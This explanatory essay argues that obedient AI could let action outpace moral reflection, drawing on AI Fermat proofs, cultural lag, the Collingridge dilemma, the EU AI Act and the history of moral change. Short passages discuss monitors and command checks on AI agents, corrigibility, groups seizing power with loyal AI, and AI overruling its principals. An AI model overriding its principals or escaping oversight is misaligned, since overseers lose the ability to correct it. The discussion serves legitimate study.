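# When AI Speeds Up Action Faster Than Moral Reflection

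## The argument that obedient AI lets action outrun moral reflection

An argument that goes back at least to 2018 holds that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous even when it does what people ask. It may let people and institutions decide and act far faster than they can work out what they ought to do, and some of what they do in the meantime will be hard or impossible to undo. Much of the other writing on the dangers of advanced AI concerns systems that pursue aims nobody gave them. The argument about obedient AI belongs partly to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI from doing harm, and partly to older debates about whether morals and laws can keep pace with technology.

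A recent case from mathematics shows how fast AI can work. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing its proof in a language that lets a computer check every step. He had five years and £1 million in public funding. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a complete formal proof. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the researcher Tianyi Peng had set out to test whether the company's AI, Claude, could make progress on the problem. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of code. Two months later Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reported that a team of 1,000 AI agents had formalized the theorem again in 28.7 hours, with no researcher steering. The team had a head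 start because it began with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first proof.

Five years against 11 days is a factor of about 166, but the two projects were not the same job. Buzzard explains the difference in *FLT* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. Claude followed a version of the proof written up in 1995, while Buzzard is formalizing the modern one. Buzzard had also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to a shared library, and to write a document through which people can explore the modern proof, which he doubts Anthropic will do. So the labour of carrying out the proof shrank to days, and the work of helping people understand it did not. (Buzzard was at a music festival in Wales when Anthropic wrote to him, took the email for a crank's, and learned the news a week later.)

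### The premises

A *principal* is the person, company or government whose instructions an AI system carries out. Here, the principal was Anthropic. *Obedient AI* reliably does what its principal asks, without a further aim to make the outcome good. Some writers call it narrowly aligned or intent-aligned. *Execution* means carrying out a chosen goal, as distinct from choosing it. *Moral reflection* is the process by which individuals or societies find out what they ought to value and do. It involves experience and changes of heart as well as argument, which is one reason to doubt that it speeds up easily.

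Formalizing a theorem calls for hardly any moral reflection. The argument is about principals who use the same AI capacity to build weapons, run a state or create new kinds of minds.

1. Obedient AI multiplies the speed of execution.
2. Moral reflection speeds up less.
3. Some of the choices that principals make in the meantime are irreversible: nobody can undo them, or only at a prohibitive cost.
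4. So principals make some irreversible choices worse than they need have made them.

The conclusion follows from the three premises only with the added assumption that more reflection would have improved at least some of the choices. That is an empirical claim, and people have disputed it. The first two premises describe a *pace mismatch*, in which consequential choices arrive faster than the moral reflection they call for.

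Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, gave an early statement of the idea in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* in December 2018. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. Even AIs aligned with their users could give people power so quickly, or put them in situations so new, that their moral development couldn't keep up. Their values would then no longer apply, or would give "essentially random answers". Dai grants that new technology would cause some of these problems without AI, but worries that AI will, by default, speed up technology more than it speeds up the understanding of how to handle it.

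Dai's version of the argument stresses novelty as much as speed. In the discussion of another post from the same month, Dai imagined someone playing a game on a very powerful computer and discovering that a species of seemingly sentient creatures has accidentally evolved in it. The player must decide whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, whether saving it first helps if they never mean to resume it, and whether it matters that identical creatures live on in other copies. People's intuitions are untested on such questions, and leaving the game running is not a safe default, since it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. A principal whose AI raises a dozen such questions in a month can't think about each for years, as someone who faced only one in a lifetime could.

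*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, AI Impacts, 2024) sets out a more general argument that leaves out obedience. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The argument is that advancing AI may bring very rapid change, and because people need time to make choices that are better than random, faster change leaves them less control. Events could move so fast that human involvement becomes negligible, and a future that humans have no continuing part in choosing is likely to be bad by human standards. The page compares this to stopping a car, where even perfect brakes can't shorten the distance the car covers before the driver reacts. An obedient AI is rather like a car with perfect brakes and steering, because it stops when told to, but someone still has to notice the need to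 stop.

Grace and colleagues distinguish several kinds of speed that could support their argument. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace. Developers may bring out new AI systems faster than earlier inventors brought out comparable technologies. AI may produce other technologies, such as weapons, unusually fast, and technical changes may alter society sooner than they used to. Any of these could shorten the time for reflection. The argument about obedient AI requires less than theirs, because humans could stay in control throughout and still use that control badly.

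### Why obedience matters

Organizations have always needed people to carry out their plans, which slowed them down. Clerks, engineers and soldiers could object, resign or work slowly. Big projects were expensive, so somebody had to approve the money. The work took months or years, during which whoever ordered it might hear complaints, see early results, lose an election or change their mind. *Friction* means any cost, delay or extra step between wanting something done and getting it done.

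This friction left room for moral reflection, mostly by accident, and put plans in front of people who had their own judgment. Obedient AI removes much of the friction and supplies no judgment in its place. A system with sound values might refuse a cruel instruction and an unreliable one might botch it, but an obedient system carries it out promptly and well. How good the outcome is therefore depends on what the principal worked out before giving the order.

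The clearest case is political. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) observe that even dictators now depend on a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and that these supporters can abandon or overthrow a leader who dissatisfies them. If AI that follows the dictator's commands could run the key functions of the state, including the army and the police, that check would disappear. They present this mainly as a danger of concentrated power, but it also bears on moral reflection, because a leader who needs thousands of willing helpers has to keep hearing, in some form, what they find intolerable.

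Something similar happens on a small and harmless scale in the way people set up AI agents today. In the second Fermat run, software checked every command before an agent could carry it out, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards, to keep the agents within safe limits. The software also sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time left, and Martin and colleagues write that each one encouraged it to keep going. That is sensible for work on a theorem, but if the goal were one that somebody ought to reconsider halfway through, the same setup would include no point for doing so unless the principal had added one.

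Friction can also do harm. Officials who can stall an unjust order can also stall a just one, and people die when medicine is delayed. Disobedient AI isn't an easy remedy either. If an AI overrules its principal whenever it judges the principal wrong, and its judgment is bad, people may be unable to correct it. There are options between these extremes. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that very capable AI advisers could differ a good deal in character. Some would cheerfully help a politician pursue narrow self-interest while others would refuse, and some would flatter the user's existing views while others would encourage the user to question them. An assistant that raises a doubt and then does as the principal decides is still obedient in the sense used here, but the principal can usually tell it to stop raising doubts.

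### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can stand in for human researchers to bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their argument, from March 2025, starts with the amount of research AI systems can do. The computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends let the amount of AI work grow about 25-fold a year, even if the models get no smarter. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. If the trends last until AI does as much research as all human researchers together, total research effort will from then on grow at close to the AI rate.

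To convey what that would be like, they imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925 and the first footprints on the Moon in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. After the European empires dissolve, 30 newly independent states form and write their constitutions within a year.

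If everything had sped up tenfold, including how fast people think, talk and age, history would take the same course. Problems arise when some things speed up more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it is hard to speed up human beings and their learning, and that many institutions keep rigid schedules. In a footnote, they give the example of the first Covid vaccine in the United States. Although everyone was trying to hurry because of the pandemic, the Food and Drug Administration held its key advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

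Speeding up technology but not people therefore has the same effect as slowing people down. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine the century from 1925 unfolding at its real pace, with all the same inventions, but with everyone awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day, a tenth of a waking day of 16 hours and 40 minutes. People would have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act on it, and they would be more likely to make a serious mistake.

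A simple ratio captures the point. Suppose that a society faces N consequential decisions a year and spends R hours a year on moral reflection about them, so that each decision gets R/N hours on average. Now let events speed up by a factor a, and reflection by a factor r. There are aN decisions a year and the equivalent of rR hours of reflection, so each decision gets

rR / aN = (r/a) × (R/N).

If the number of decisions grows by a factor of a and the total time for reflection grows by a factor of r, the reflection available per decision falls to r/a of what it was. For example, a government department might spend 1,000 hours a year thinking through ten hard cases, or 100 hours on each. If events speed up tenfold (a = 10), it faces 100 cases a year and has 10r hours for each.

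| Speed-up of reflection (r) | r/a | Hours per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1/10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 |

The top row shows the world where people are awake for an hour and forty minutes, and in the bottom row action and reflection speed up equally. The middle row is perhaps the most instructive. Reflection there is twice as fast, which would be a remarkable achievement, but each case still gets only a fifth of the thought it used to get.

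Simple assumptions give a value of r near 2. Suppose half the time spent on reflection goes to reading, gathering facts and comparing arguments, which AI can do instantly, and the other half goes to living with a policy, hearing from those it hurts and changing one's mind, which takes as long as ever. Reflection then takes half as long, so r is 2, however good the AI becomes. For r to reach 10, AI would have to eliminate nine-tenths of the time reflection takes. Programmers know this as Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get.

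The ratio is crude, however. The first hour of thought about a question is usually worth more than the hundredth, so a decision made in a tenth of the time may keep more than a tenth of its quality. The ratio is also an average, and people can spread their attention unevenly. If only one decision in ten needs careful thought, and people can tell which one, they can spend all their thinking time on it and lose little on the rest.

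### What would defeat the premises

AI can complete tasks faster without making events happen faster. Proofs suit AI unusually well because a computer can check each step immediately, without waiting for a crop to grow or a patient to recover. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect progress to speed up most in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. If most consequential projects are slow in this way, the overall acceleration may stay small even if AI does astonishing things at a desk. AI Impacts also lists objections to its own argument, including that AI may not accelerate progress much more than other classes of technology have. Another is that the argument from speed would seem to justify concern about a wide range of technologies, which makes it a poor guide to which ones deserve it. This second objection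 is weaker for obedient AI, which can carry out orders itself, whereas the telegraph sped up orders that people still had to carry out.

Reflection might also keep up with action. The premise fails only if r is at least as large as a, so it isn't enough for AI merely to help people think. AI Impacts also notes that AI may speed up the detection of risks and the response to them along with the risks themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could come to support or even outperform human reasoning on difficult ethical questions, but they still expect the speed of human brains and the timetables of institutions to hold back good decisions. Procurement or privacy rules may keep officials from using the best systems, or officials may follow only the advice they already find appealing. Wiser systems may also arrive too late. If a group used moderately capable AI to seize a country, it would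 control later systems too, so people could not turn to them to restore the balance.

The second premise could also fail because societies have already settled many moral questions, and decisions that fall under those conclusions need no new reflection. Faster fraud, for example, doesn't require anyone to reconsider whether fraud is wrong. A tenfold rise in decisions therefore matters only to the extent that the decisions are of a new kind, as with Dai's creatures in the game. Nobody knows how many will be, but the coming problems that MacAskill and Moorhouse list, including the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space, do not seem to be ones that existing morality has already settled.

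If principals can easily undo their mistakes, the third premise fails and speed may help, because they learn from each attempt and try again sooner. Most choices in business and government are probably easy to undo, but the argument requires only a few that are not. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer several candidates: a regime that loyal machines keep in power, a binding commitment that outlasts the wish to keep it, and a first claim on distant star systems that nobody can later overturn. These examples are speculative, but mistakes that kill people are real and cannot be undone.

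The argument's remaining assumption, which is unstated, is that reflection improves choices. AI Impacts questions whether deliberate steering plays a large part in the survival of civilizations. If outcomes depend mostly on luck, competition or geography, more time to think would change little. Reflection can also lead people astray. Someone may reason from a grand theory of society to the conclusion that a class of people must die, when instinctive horror would have stopped them. Such cases are a reason to distrust some kinds of reflection, especially the solitary and abstract kind. They hardly favour haste, since other people often discovered that the theory was wrong by arguing and by living with the results.

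Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is only about how a hurried choice compares with the same choice made after more thought, not about whether a world with AI is better or worse than one without it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they are not arguing that accelerated progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate. Faster progress could bring cures and wealth generations sooner, and people who died waiting for them in a slower world would have had a legitimate complaint. They view the past hundred years similarly, as a time of chaos and tragedy that left the world richer and freer but could have left it much better still if people had made the key decisions more wisely.

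## Theories of why norms and laws lag behind technology

The worry that technology changes faster than morals is much older than AI. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn named one version of it *cultural lag* and tried to measure the lag in years. He distinguished material culture, meaning physical things such as houses, factories and machines, from the customs, beliefs and laws by which people adapt to them. Ogburn argued that material culture usually changes first and that the adaptive part follows after a delay, during which people live by rules that suited earlier conditions.

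### Industrial accidents and cultural lag

Ogburn tested his theory mainly on workplace injuries in the United States. When most people farmed or made things by hand, accidents were few, and the common law handled them tolerably well because an injured person could sue whoever had been negligent. Then machines and railways made accidents common. From about 1840, courts also excused employers if the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, had been careless, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's carelessness. In one New York study of 902 accidents, 44% of the injured received no compensation, not even for medical expenses.

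The remedy was workers' compensation, under which employers pay injured workers without a lawsuit over who was to blame. Ogburn dated the need for it to between 1850 and 1870. About 3.5 million men worked in industry, transport and trade in 1870. At the rate he calculated from 1913 figures, one death per thousand workers a year, their work would have killed about 3,500 of them that year. No state had a general compensation law in force before 1910, but 42 of the 48 states had one by 1921. Ogburn put the lag at about half a century.

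Germany had a scheme by 1884, so for much of that time nobody in America needed to invent the idea. Ogburn attributed the delay to other obstacles. Most state legislatures met only every two years. Workers felt the need for change, but it had to be made by society as a whole, including the people who would pay for it. Customs also acquire moral standing, so giving them up feels wrong. An AI system that drafted a perfect compensation law in 1885 would not have removed any of these obstacles.

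Ogburn expected new lags to appear while people were still closing the old ones, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*. The number of lags open at once is the rate at which new changes arrive multiplied by the time each adjustment takes. With two big changes a decade and fifty years to adjust to each, a society has ten adjustments under way. If changes come ten times as often and adjustment takes just as long, it has a hundred. The theory predicts roughly this for advanced AI. The prediction would be wrong if societies adjusted faster as technology sped up, or if they regularly adapted before a new tool spread. Ogburn thought adapting in advance was possible but would take a very high degree of planning and prediction.

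### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, saw the difficulty as one of prediction. To avoid a technology's harms, people have to know about them while they can still change the technology. Collingridge argued in 1980 that this seldom happens, a problem known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, jobs, investments and other technologies depend on the technology, and "control has become costly and slow", in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

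The dilemma suggests that people will have only a short time in which they know enough about advanced AI to act and can still act easily, and that the faster organizations adopt AI, the shorter this time will be. A run of cases in which people foresaw the main harms early, or undid an entrenched technology without much trouble, would be evidence against the dilemma. There are some such cases. In 1987, for example, governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons, which were then in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world. *Social Control of Technological Risks* may help explain such successes, since it counts legal authority and political support, as well as technical skill, among the things that control requires. Political support can grow once people see the damage, even while the technical job gets harder.

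Collingridge's best-known remedy was to prefer technologies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be mistakes. Genus and Stirling point out that he also recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that still work tolerably when forecasts prove wrong, and making experts less dogmatic. A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few huge plants. People may also know enough about similar decisions to avoid big mistakes before they understand the particular technology.

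David Collingridge called a technology *corrigible* if it could be corrected. AI safety researchers now use the word for an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. An AI can be corrigible in their sense but not in Collingridge's. Suppose a government runs its tax office, courts and hospitals on a perfectly obedient system that officials can switch off at any time. If no staff remain who know how to do the work, officials won't dare to switch it off.

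### The pacing problem and the slowness of democracy

In 2011 the American law professor Gary Marchant and others described a *pacing problem*, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and ethics meant to govern it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how lawmakers must either regulate before they have the facts or do nothing. Drafting laws in general terms doesn't reliably solve this problem. The US Congress tried to keep the Copyright Act of 1976 neutral between technologies, but home video recorders and then digital streaming still produced disputes that its drafters had not foreseen.

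On this view, lawmakers will tend to write AI rules for systems that are already out of date, or to wait too long. To some extent, though, old laws cover new AI without much strain, which counts against the theory. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that AI companies are, or should be, subject to the ordinary law of negligence, consumer protection, competition and intellectual property, and notes that in 2025 Anthropic settled a copyright case for the largest known recovery in history. That case is only partial evidence against the theory, because the settled claims concerned book piracy, an old kind of wrong. Courts are still working out the newer question of whether a company may train AI on copyrighted work without permission.

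Law can also be revised. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) stresses that legislatures amend and repeal laws, judges reinterpret them, and a legal system can even change its procedures for making law. The paper still predicts that the pacing problem will return as AI develops. The obvious suggestion is for legislatures to act faster.

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues that democratic politics is slow because people have to find out what they want, organize, argue and compromise, which takes longer the more their views differ. Markets, science and the media have sped up much more than this process can, so politics falls out of step with them, which Rosa calls *desynchronisation*. Decisions then move to bodies that can act faster, such as ministries, courts and companies, and elected politicians end up reacting to events. If Rosa is right, advanced AI will push more decisions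 out of parliaments, and a parliament that kept up by cutting its debates short would lose what made it worth having. Parliaments that kept control of the main decisions through a period of very fast change, with the public still properly involved, would be evidence against his theory.

### The European AI Act

These ideas can be compared with the timeline of the European Union's AI Act. The Act regulates AI mainly according to the risk of each use and places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The dates of the legal steps below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), and the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

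| Date | Step in the law | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3, from 2020, is OpenAI's main language model |
| December 2022 | The Council, which represents national governments, adopts its position | OpenAI released ChatGPT six days earlier |
| December 2023 | The Council and Parliament agree on a text | GPT-4 came out in March; Google's Gemini arrives the same week |
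| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | GPT-4o came out in May |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models begin to apply | GPT-5 follows five days later |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk rules | Google released Gemini 3 the day before |
| July 2026 | The postponement enters into force | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 follows in November |

High-risk uses include screening CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The rules for such stand-alone systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission announced a delay in 2025, and six days before the rules were due to apply, the postponement moved them to 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after they were first proposed. Rules for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices will now apply in August 2028.

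The pacing problem explains this case only in part. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, says the main reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up the bodies to assess compliance. The Commission had asked two European standards organizations in May 2023 to write the standards. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing, and the first standard came out only in October 2026. New models were not the main obstacle. Employers were already using software to sort CVs in 2021, and a rule about doing so fairly does not become outdated each time a company releases a better model. Rosa's account also fits only in part, because the legislature did leave the technical detail to outside experts, but it was the experts who were slow.

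The slow pace of lawmaking even did some good. The Commission's proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, and the long negotiations gave the Council and Parliament time to add one. A faster legislature would have passed the law without covering what soon became the most prominent kind of AI.

The same institutions could also move quickly. While negotiating the postponement, they added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Lawmakers had plenty of drafting to do, but they already agreed that sexual abuse is wrong. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported that the ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Negotiators agreed on the text on 7 May 2026, Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to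 57, with 174 abstentions, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

### A proposal for moral checks before release

*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) applies the pacing problem to AI companies as well as to legislatures. It reviews 130 empirical studies and argues that under commercial pressure, engineers focus on what they can measure, such as speed and benchmark scores, and overlook harms to other people. Human reviewers tire when work comes fast and start approving whatever is in front of them. The paper therefore proposes a series of checks before a model is trained and before it is released, some of them automatic, which nobody at the company can override.

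The checks include pass-or-fail tripwires. Suppose a company scores a model from 0 to 1 on four ethical criteria, and the model gets 0.9 on three of them and 0.1 on the fourth. The average is 0.7, which might look acceptable. With a tripwire on the fourth criterion, the 0.1 stops the release whatever the other scores are.

This usefully extends the older theories by placing the lag inside the organizations that build AI, where people make many of the decisions long before any legislator hears of them. Amin and colleagues worry that moral judgment is falling behind as well as law, but they have not measured how far. Their diagram of AI advancing exponentially while oversight advances linearly is conceptual, and none of their four research questions is about how fast moral judgment changes. A tripwire also works only for harms that somebody has already thought of and decided not to accept.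 The proposal does require an independent board to ratify the values a model should respect, but that board would have to deliberate at human speed.

### Objections to the idea of a lag

Many scholars of technology reject the idea that machines change by themselves and morals follow. According to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, most specialists think that society shapes technology, whereas politicians and computer scientists often speak of AI as a force out of control. If people choose the pace of AI, they could choose a slower one. Ogburn would have accepted part of this criticism, since he allowed that ideas can come first and gave the example of religion, which shapes the buildings people worship in. But however a technology came about, its physical features still matter once people rely on it. American investors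 and engineers chose to build railways, and the law was still slow to deal with the accidents that followed.

Another objection is that calling a law late requires knowing what the right law would be. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of Ogburn's idea, argues that it appealed to social scientists because it let them take sides on social questions while appearing to measure something. Someone who wants strict rules will see the postponement of the AI Act as more lag. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act overregulates, so a well-adjusted law would have fewer rules, and that the EU has only bought itself time instead of fixing it. Ogburn admitted that no adjustment is perfect and that a proposed reform doesn't prove a lag. He could still fairly say that workers' compensation was better than what came before,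 as a person can recognize an injustice without knowing the ideal law. Such comparisons are harder for questions like the rights of digital minds, where people disagree about what would count as an improvement.

Law sometimes comes before the technology it governs. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred countries from claiming the Moon two years before anyone stood on it. Such cases show that law does not always follow technology, though few lag theorists claim that it must. Laws written early can also fail to cover what later needs regulating, as the AI Act would have without the chapter on general-purpose models that was added later.

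One objection to theories of lag is that technology changes the values people use to judge it. The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and others call this *technomoral change*. Reliable contraception, for example, helped change people's views about sex. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) looked for early signs of such change in online discussions of Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera and display. They found people working out new meanings of privacy as they argued about the device. They suggest that such discussions provide evidence for modest predictions about how a value may change.

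The Collingridge dilemma may have a further difficulty, since by the time people know a technology's effects, they may be judging them by standards that the technology helped to form. A society used to AI companions might see no harm in them, either because it has learned something or because it has forgotten what it used to value. The older standard isn't always the right one. People often learn what matters to them only by living with something new, which is one reason they can't do all their moral reflection in advance.

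### Rules and values

Apart from work on technomoral change, these theories are mostly about rules catching up with technology. They apply best where people already know, or could soon agree, what they want the rules to achieve, as with compensation for injured workers or the ban on sexual images made without consent. The argument about obedient AI concerns whether what people want is right. A legislature that passed every AI law on time would still be a principal, directing its own AI according to values that might be mistaken. A company could follow all those laws and still use AI to do something its own staff would later be ashamed of. Faster lawmaking would not help someone like Wei Dai's player, who has to decide what is owed to the creatures in a game. Such questions require people, sometimes whole populations, to change their minds for good reasons, which may take much longer than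 the six or seven years of the AI Act.

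## The historical record of how long moral change takes

Some of the best-known moral changes of the past 250 years took 24 to 68 years of organized campaigning, and much longer if counted from the first well-known challenges. The table gives both counts for four changes that largely succeeded and one that is unfinished.

| Change | Early challenge | Organized campaign | End point | Years from challenge | Years from campaign |
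|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition of slavery in most British colonies | 1688 | 1787 | 1833 | 145 | 46 |
| Votes for women in France | 1790 | 1876 | 1944 | 154 | 68 |
| End of foot-binding in China | 1660s | 1870s | about 1920 | about 255 | about 45 |
| Same-sex marriage in the United States | 1970 | 1991 | 2015 | 45 | 24 |
| Treatment of farmed animals | 1789 | 1967 | unfinished | 237 so far | 59 so far |

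The start dates are open to dispute. The first row begins with four settlers in Pennsylvania who signed a protest against slavery, but enslaved people had objected all along. The last row begins with Jeremy Bentham's remark that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, but some ancient writers had thought much the same. Someone who wants moral change to look slower can start the count from an earlier objector. The campaign dates are somewhat firmer, because committees, societies and lawsuits leave records.

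These examples are also selective, because they are changes that most people, or at least most people who write about moral progress, now approve of. In 1925 a similar list might have included eugenics. Indiana passed the first American compulsory sterilization law in 1907, about 30 states followed, and many educated reformers considered the policy enlightened. A list of successes can show how long those changes took, but it can't show much about how often a new moral conviction turns out to be right.

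### Five timelines

The British campaign to end the slave trade grew quickly after a small committee formed in London in 1787. Within a few years, according to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), Britain was full of antislavery pamphlets, poems and sermons. Local groups petitioned Parliament, and people of different classes and churches boycotted sugar grown by slaves. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords held the measure up, and a conservative backlash against the French Revolution then stalled the movement. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833, though most of the people freed had to keep working for their former owners until 1838.

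Little of that delay was spent thinking. Between the vote of 1792 and the ban of 1807, the moral question barely changed, while British ships carried hundreds of thousands more Africans across the Atlantic. The 46 years include the time taken by politics and war as well as reflection, so they are a poor estimate of how long the British needed to reflect.

In France the philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet argued in 1790 that women should have the vote. The first French society for women's suffrage dates from 1876. The lower house of parliament voted in favour in 1919, the Senate blocked the reform for the next two decades, and women got the vote in 1944. By then women in New Zealand had been voting for 51 years. Swiss men rejected women's suffrage by about two to one in 1959 and accepted it by a similar margin in 1971.

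Foot-binding lasted for centuries and then ended, in many places, within a generation. Families bound young girls' feet to keep them small, which left many of the girls in pain for life. An emperor banned the practice in the 1660s, but the court soon gave up enforcing it. Missionaries and Chinese converts founded a society against foot-binding in the 1870s, and Chinese reformers took up the cause over the next 20 years. When the American researcher Sidney Gamble surveyed a rural county south of Beijing in the 1920s, almost all the women born before 1890 had bound feet, and practically none of the youngest girls did. The practice lasted longer elsewhere.

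American opinion on same-sex marriage is the best-measured case. The polling company Gallup (2026) found 27% of adults in favour in 1996, 53% in May 2011 and 71% in 2022 and 2023. To find out how unusual this was, Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, compared 483 attitude questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The average answer moved by 0.34 percentage points a year, and approval of same-sex marriage by 1.76. A rise of 44 points, from 27% to 71%, takes 25 years at the faster rate and about 130 at the average one. (Many of the 483 questions had nothing to do with morality, and there was no reason for opinion on them to move far.)

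The campaign to protect farmed animals is unfinished. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and the European Union agreed in 1999 to ban the barest cages for hens from 2012. Yet people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, far more than when the campaign began. The Sentience Institute, which researches social movements, has studied British antislavery for lessons that opponents of animal farming could use, and one of its main recommendations is to focus on changing institutions. Nobody knows whether this movement is still years from winning, as British antislavery was in the 1790s, or will never win. If it fails, it will probably be left out of later lists of moral change, which will make such change look more reliable than it is.

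### Fast changes for the worse

Moral change can be fast and terrible. Jews in the German states spent most of the nineteenth century gaining equal rights. Prussia made them citizens in 1812, with many exceptions, and from 1871 they had full legal equality throughout the German Empire. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the government took less than three years to undo this. It dismissed most Jewish civil servants in April 1933, and in September 1935 the Nuremberg Laws took away Jews' citizenship and forbade them to marry other Germans. Within another ten years, the regime and its collaborators had murdered about six million Jews.

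A dictatorship made these changes, so they don't show how fast ordinary Germans changed their beliefs. Some had held antisemitic views for years, some came to hold them, and others went along out of fear or ambition. The regime only needed enough people to comply, and it could get compliance much faster than a reform movement can get agreement.

Long shifts in opinion can also partly reverse in a democracy. After rising for more than 20 years, American support for same-sex marriage fell from 71% in 2023 to 65% in May 2026. Each year's drop was within the polls' margin of error, but support fell three years running. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that most of the change was among Republicans. Republican support was 49% in 2023, according to Gallup's *U.S. Same-Sex Marriage Support Holds at 71% High*, and 37% in 2026.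 Opponents of same-sex marriage would call the decline an improvement.

### Rival accounts of the causes

People had good arguments against slavery long before 1787, so arguments alone can't explain why a group came together in Britain against the slave trade only in the late 1780s. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview in Asterisk, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that this happened because the American Revolution changed Britain's political and moral climate. Britons and Americans had spent years accusing each other of hypocrisy about liberty, and opposing the trade became a way to prove one's own side sincere. If Brown is right, a different outcome in America might have delayed abolition by decades. In another interview, for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he discusses how scattered objections grew into a movement over about 150 years, and whether industrialization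 would have ended slavery anyway, though there is no way to test this.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson puts more weight on organized opposition from the people who are wronged. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she argues that careful thinkers reasoning alone tend to reach conclusions that suit people like themselves. Her example is Condorcet, who wanted equal rights for women immediately because anything less violated their rights. He also thought slavery violated the rights of the enslaved, but he proposed to free them so gradually that most would have spent decades more in slavery. He worried about the economy and the slaveholders' fortunes, and apparently didn't notice that he was applying two standards.

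American slaveholders wrote volumes arguing that slaves were better off than free workers in the North. Anderson thinks the best reply was people's behavior, since slaves kept escaping to the North and free workers did not stream south asking to be enslaved. On this account, running away, breaking tools, petitioning and boycotting are part of moral inquiry, because they show what people will not accept and make it harder for the powerful to carry on as usual.

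Anderson also argues that people test moral principles by living under them, in what philosophers call *experiments in living*. A society adopts a new arrangement, sees how it affects everyone concerned and revises its principles accordingly. *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) applies this idea to Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery. All three tried out systems of free labour, and the freed people's disputes over the terms shaped how others came to understand freedom. It is hard to see how anyone could have worked this out beforehand, since the people who knew most about the question had no say in it before emancipation.

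The obvious objection is that enslaved people had resisted for centuries without bringing slavery down. Preachers and pamphleteers persuaded many Britons who had never met a slave to sign abolitionist petitions. John Newton, who later wrote "Amazing Grace", had no scruples about the slave trade while he worked in it. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. This supports Anderson's claim that an individual's conscience is weak on its own, but the challenge that reached Newton was largely argument. Protest doesn't guarantee progress either, since reactionary movements also organize.

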